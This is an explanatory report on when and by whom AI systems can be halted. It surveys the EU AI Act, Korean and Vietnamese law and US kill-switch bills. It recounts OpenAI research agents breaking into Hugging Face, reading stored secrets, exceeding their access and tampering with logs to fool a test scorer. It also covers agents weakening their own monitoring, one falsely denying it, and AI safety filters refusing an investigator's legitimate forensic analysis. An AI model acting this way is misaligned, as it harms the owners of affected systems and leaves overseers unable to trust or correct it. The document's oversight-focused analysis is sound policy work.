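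Delay mattered more on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

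OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it and a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. In between, on 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's new monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. Staff still check the alarm before acting, but they are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Applied to the alert of 19 July, this rule would have required a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

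OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after learning what these agents did. The claim also covers only detection, and a faster alert would not have helped on 27 June if the person who received it had made the same decision.

The number of other alerts that staff correctly dismissed matters for judging their decision in June, because hindsight makes the June alert stand out. The evidence also comes largely from OpenAI. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the independent groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the decision not to stop in June, the alert of 5 July and the response on 19 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face had to correct its description of how long the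 attack lasted, because only about two and a half of the four and a half days took place inside its systems.

Hugging Face also encountered a false stop when it asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

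### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, the US government had stopped two AI models before anyone had shown that they caused harm. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Unlike Mythos 5, it had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

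On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later relaxed the restrictions in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new filter.

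The first sign was a demonstration that someone could bypass the safeguards. The government relied on this demonstration but, Perez notes, disclosed no specific finding about national security. Its argument is still easy to understand, because the filters separated the public model from the restricted one, and bypassing them could have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected users. If the government had waited for proof of harm, a halt might have come too late.

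Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was open, fair and based on technical facts.

Much of this dispute is about how much harm the halt could prevent, which is M in the stopping rule. If attackers could get the same help from another model, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent little harm even if it was dangerous. If its abilities were much greater than other models', M could be large enough to justify a halt on weak evidence. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the government's evidence and the results of testing the same method on competing models.

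Anthropic obeyed the order without delay but disputed the government's reasons, and the two disagreed over authority and evidence. The government used export controls because no law specifically provided for halting an AI model, and it did not publish the order or its legal basis. The halt was much broader than the order required because Anthropic could not verify nationality, so it also cut off many users whom the order did not cover.

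The outcome does not show who was right. The new filter suggests that there was a real weakness, but also that a narrower remedy was possible. An absence of known attacks during the 19 days could mean either that the halt worked or that there was little danger. The order remains unpublished, so most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic, which opposed it.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

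The people in these cases could assume that a monitor's alarm or silence reflected what the system was doing. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which that assumption failed. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

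The agents' motives matter less for deciding when to halt them than for fixing the models. A person who relies on a weakened monitor makes an error of omission whether the agent meant to deceive them or was only trying to finish its task. An agent's denial is little reason to rule out tampering.

METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, mainly to fool the software that scored the test. Anyone relying on those logs to decide whether to stop the test could have been misled as well.

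OpenAI found both October cases, so its oversight had not failed completely, but two cases chosen by the company cannot show how many others it missed. An organisation could pause the agent after any unexplained change to a monitor's settings, without waiting for evidence of further harm. Some pauses would interrupt legitimate maintenance, but staff could reduce these interruptions by changing settings through an account the agent cannot use.

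## What laws and official guidance say about who may order a halt

When the US government wanted two of Anthropic's models suspended in June 2026, it used export controls, because no American law gave an official the power to halt an AI system. The EU and several Asian countries do have laws on stopping AI, and politicians elsewhere proposed more that year. Most of these rules are meant to make a stop possible, but few specify who decides when to stop a system.

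Perez compares such rules by asking four questions: what a stop can reach, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The last two are easy to confuse. On an escalator, the evidence is a person in trouble, and anyone who sees this knows enough to press the button. Under California's refinery rule, any worker's observation can lead to a recommendation, but ordering the shutdown requires a qualified operator's knowledge.

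### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. These are products and safety components that EU safety law already regulates, and systems used in listed areas such as education, hiring and policing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents fall under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent tidying files on a laptop, like Matt Shumer's, is probably not high-risk.

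The duties have also not taken effect yet. EU governments approved a delay in June 2026, so the duties will now apply to systems in the listed areas from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to let the person overseeing it interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, which would be hard to define for an agent halfway through moving a company's records.

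This wording requires that a person be able to stop the system, but it does not bar a machine from also making that decision. The Act's preamble also calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override. A provider could therefore probably use a machine-only or stop-first arrangement, as long as a person can also stop the system.

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object to placing the duty on the provider, because the bias arises among the staff of the deployer, the organisation using the system. The bias would also be hard to prove in court, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased person would have chosen.

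The cockpit experiments also give reason to doubt that awareness is enough. Students who learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no alert. Awareness may therefore do more to prevent false stops than missed ones. The Act's definition has a similar weakness because it covers reliance on a system's "output", and a monitor that overlooks a harmful action may produce no output.

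Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Requiring two people to agree before an arrest makes sense because it prevents some wrong identifications, even though it also rejects some correct ones. The same rule would be dangerous for a halt, since either person could keep a harmful system running by disagreeing or being unavailable.

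Article 26(5) is the closest the Act comes to a duty to halt. It requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

### Who presses the button, and when

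The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify whether that includes authority to halt the system without asking a manager. A bank might comply even if it gave an employee a stop button but required two managers to approve its use.

No public authority can order the overseer to press the stop button. National authorities can make a company withdraw or recall a system, and the Commission can do the same for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Perez notes that these powers mainly concern whether a product stays on the market.

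Most of the evidence comes from the provider, who writes the instructions that the deployer follows when monitoring the system. The Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks that the instructions leave out. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. Perez points out that the duty to act can then pass to a company less able to stop the system.

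The Act's deadlines are far too long for an emergency, such as an agent deleting a database in nine seconds. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. A national authority can give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. The deployer's duty to suspend use has no deadline in hours or minutes. These rules might still keep a company from continuing to use a dangerous system.

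The Act also does not settle who is responsible when an overseer halts a system by mistake. People will notice if an overseer wrongly halts a hiring system on the day of a deadline, but perhaps nobody will notice if the overseer lets it run and it unfairly rejects some applicants. Overseers therefore have a reason to wait unless people who stop a system in good faith are protected.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes the same pressure on operators, who may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. The guidance gives the example of the algorithm that Britain's exam regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the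 algorithm.

The EDPS also warns that human oversight works only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that helps them intervene. Unlike Britain's nuclear inspectors, it does not give a number of minutes. A company could turn the advice into a test by measuring how long its staff take to stop a system and comparing this with the time available.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

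Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about halting a system. These requirements let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require developers to build in the ability to halt the system.

The ratio overstates the gap, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international agreements, technical standards and company commitments, few of which could bind anyone. Seven of the other fifteen contain a stop requirement, but only three of those seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it runs.

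The remaining four restrict a service or its use. Under one Californian law, for example, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed a system's ability to label AI-made content. Government lawyers can enforce this in court, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

South Korea gives public officials the most direct power to order a halt. Under a 2020 law, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no organisation exists to exercise it. The responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how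 to implement one, which suggests that the technology for carrying out a shutdown is less developed than the legal power to require it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is clearer about who decides. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agency can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete national arrangement, though for new systems it generally applies only after an incident.

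In the United States, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York will from January 2027. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority that receives a report power to halt the model. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or deployment in some circumstances. They do not provide for halting a model that is already running, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this.

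These laws also tend to assume that someone can stop an AI system at a single point. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the company providing the model cuts off access to it, the agent's program may still carry out commands the model has already issued. None of the forty instruments provides for a halt at several of these places at once.

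A stop order also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. If an agent obeys every plausible order to stop, anyone can make it stop when it shouldn't.

### The kill-switch proposals

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide on a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models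 proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very large model, and that those that defy an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

Possible triggers include an AI hiding its abilities or evading a shutdown, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. That description alone would fit many ordinary mistakes by AI agents, so its scope would depend heavily on how the Secretary applied it.

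The bill might have done little to stop the Hugging Face attack in progress. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, lists what officials must find out before they order a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it has worked. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later, so nobody would have known where to send the order. The bill's duty to report incidents might have helped more, because OpenAI had seen agents using the unauthorised message board in May.

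Other American proposals followed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy's bill would join Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill, with no vote scheduled on any of them. Representative Tom Kean has also introduced a kill-switch bill. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described AI kill switches as something policymakers had proposed.

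California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order seems to be a step towards a power to halt AI systems, but does not seem to grant that power yet. In early October, Perez found no American law or order specific to AI that let anyone halt a running system.

Two earlier Californian bills failed. One, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to set out in advance when they would shut a model down. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, so the bill took some account of the harm from unnecessary shutdowns.

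The other, the PAUSE Act, is the only proposal in Perez's survey with a clear stop-first design. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. Software would almost certainly have had to detect the crisis and make the initial decision to stop. The moderator would have worked for the company, so nobody outside it would have had a say in the decision.

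*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. One objection, suggested by the headline, is that a British switch would not stop systems created in the United States. But it could apply to data centres in Britain and perhaps to services sold there. Britain had no binding AI law as of July 2026, so companies themselves make most decisions about halting AI systems.

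| Rule or proposal | Who decides on the halt | What has to happen first | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | Not specified | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | It has reason to see a risk | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
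| Vietnam, AI law | The company or a state agency | Usually a serious incident | In force |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that the bill covers | In a House subcommittee in October |
| California, PAUSE Act | Probably software, then a company moderator | Two signs of crisis in 72 hours | Did not pass |
| UK | No official with a specific power | Not applicable | Government rejected a kill switch |

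*Who would decide under the main rules and proposals.*

None of these measures gives the first decision to a court, probably because courts are slow. Courts could still review an order afterwards.

### Whether a person has to decide

Most of these rules assume that a person, or an organisation run by people, will decide whether to halt the system. Several legal scholars think this is too much to expect of a person. Ben Green examined forty-one policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Perez reports that Green concluded the policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by requiring checks that people cannot perform.

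The evidence from AI agents supports Green for quick, repetitive checks. Anthropic's paid testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. People did better in other conditions. The trauma doctors almost never switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation, and Yan's participants blocked more than half of the overreach when they had to approve every action. An oversight rule is therefore easier to defend with evidence that people can do the particular check it requires.

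A related criticism is that the human overseer takes the blame without control. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call someone in this position a "liability sponge". The driver of Uber's test car, for example, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She bore some blame, but the company had designed the system that depended on her attention. The EDPS likewise warns organisations not to add a person to deflect accountability.

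Perez goes further and argues that a halt need not depend on a person. The safest design may be one where the machine halts first and then calls someone ("stop-first"), or one where it overrides the person. Some aircraft already have flight controls that can override the pilots to keep the plane within safe limits.

Aviation also gives reason for caution about this argument. EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated system unexpectedly pushed the nose down and contributed to two fatal crashes. The pilots had little information about the system and struggled to override it. A machine that can overrule people needs accurate sensors and a way for people to regain control when the machine is wrong.

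One argument for human authority is accountability. Someone who loses a service because of a halt should be able to ask who ordered it, why, and how to appeal. A monitor cannot lose its job or answer to voters. But a person can be accountable without making every decision as it happens. When a stock exchange pauses trading automatically, the people who set the limit can answer for it. A company could similarly name the person responsible for a monitor's threshold and let the monitor act alone.

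Some decisions to halt also depend on disputed values. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much risk from a bypassed safeguard would justify taking a useful model away from everyone. A monitor might estimate the chance of misuse, but deciding how much misuse a society should accept calls for people with some public legitimacy.

But the same people may stop a system for bad reasons. Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch under the AI Kill Switch Act. Any administration with this power could be tempted to halt a model that embarrassed it or competed with a favoured company, and to cite national security as the reason. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut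 off and when it would be justified. Public fear could add pressure to halt a system. Frazier cites a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

A government can also make good-faith mistakes, which do more damage when the halt is broad. Feldgoise and colleagues note that disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre.

Perez's proposal partly addresses this danger. It would let an agency order computing companies and other infrastructure firms to interrupt specified activity by AI agents to prevent serious, imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming. Each order would expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review. These limits would make a politically motivated stop harder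 to prolong, though they would not prevent one.

The arguments for machine stops and for human authority mostly concern halts of different sizes, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Perez's case for leaving people out is most convincing when a monitor blocks one command or pauses one agent, because there may be only seconds to act and a mistake is easy to reverse. The arguments about values and political abuse matter most when someone withdraws a model from millions of users, where there is usually more time to decide and a false stop does far more harm. None of the rules in the table above clearly distinguishes these two kinds of halt.

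A person who makes the final decision may still rely on evidence from a machine. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. They warn that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight, and call for research on how to check it.

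Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that once AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and may be able to disguise evidence. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence, but Perez considers this a poor response to a system that can tamper with that evidence.

An official who has an hour to act on an AI-written assessment may have full legal authority to order a halt but little independent basis for deciding. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated if the people making it rely heavily on a system's recommendations. For halts, this would mean testing the monitor as if no person reviewed its output, and giving the official at least one source of evidence that the monitored system cannot alter.
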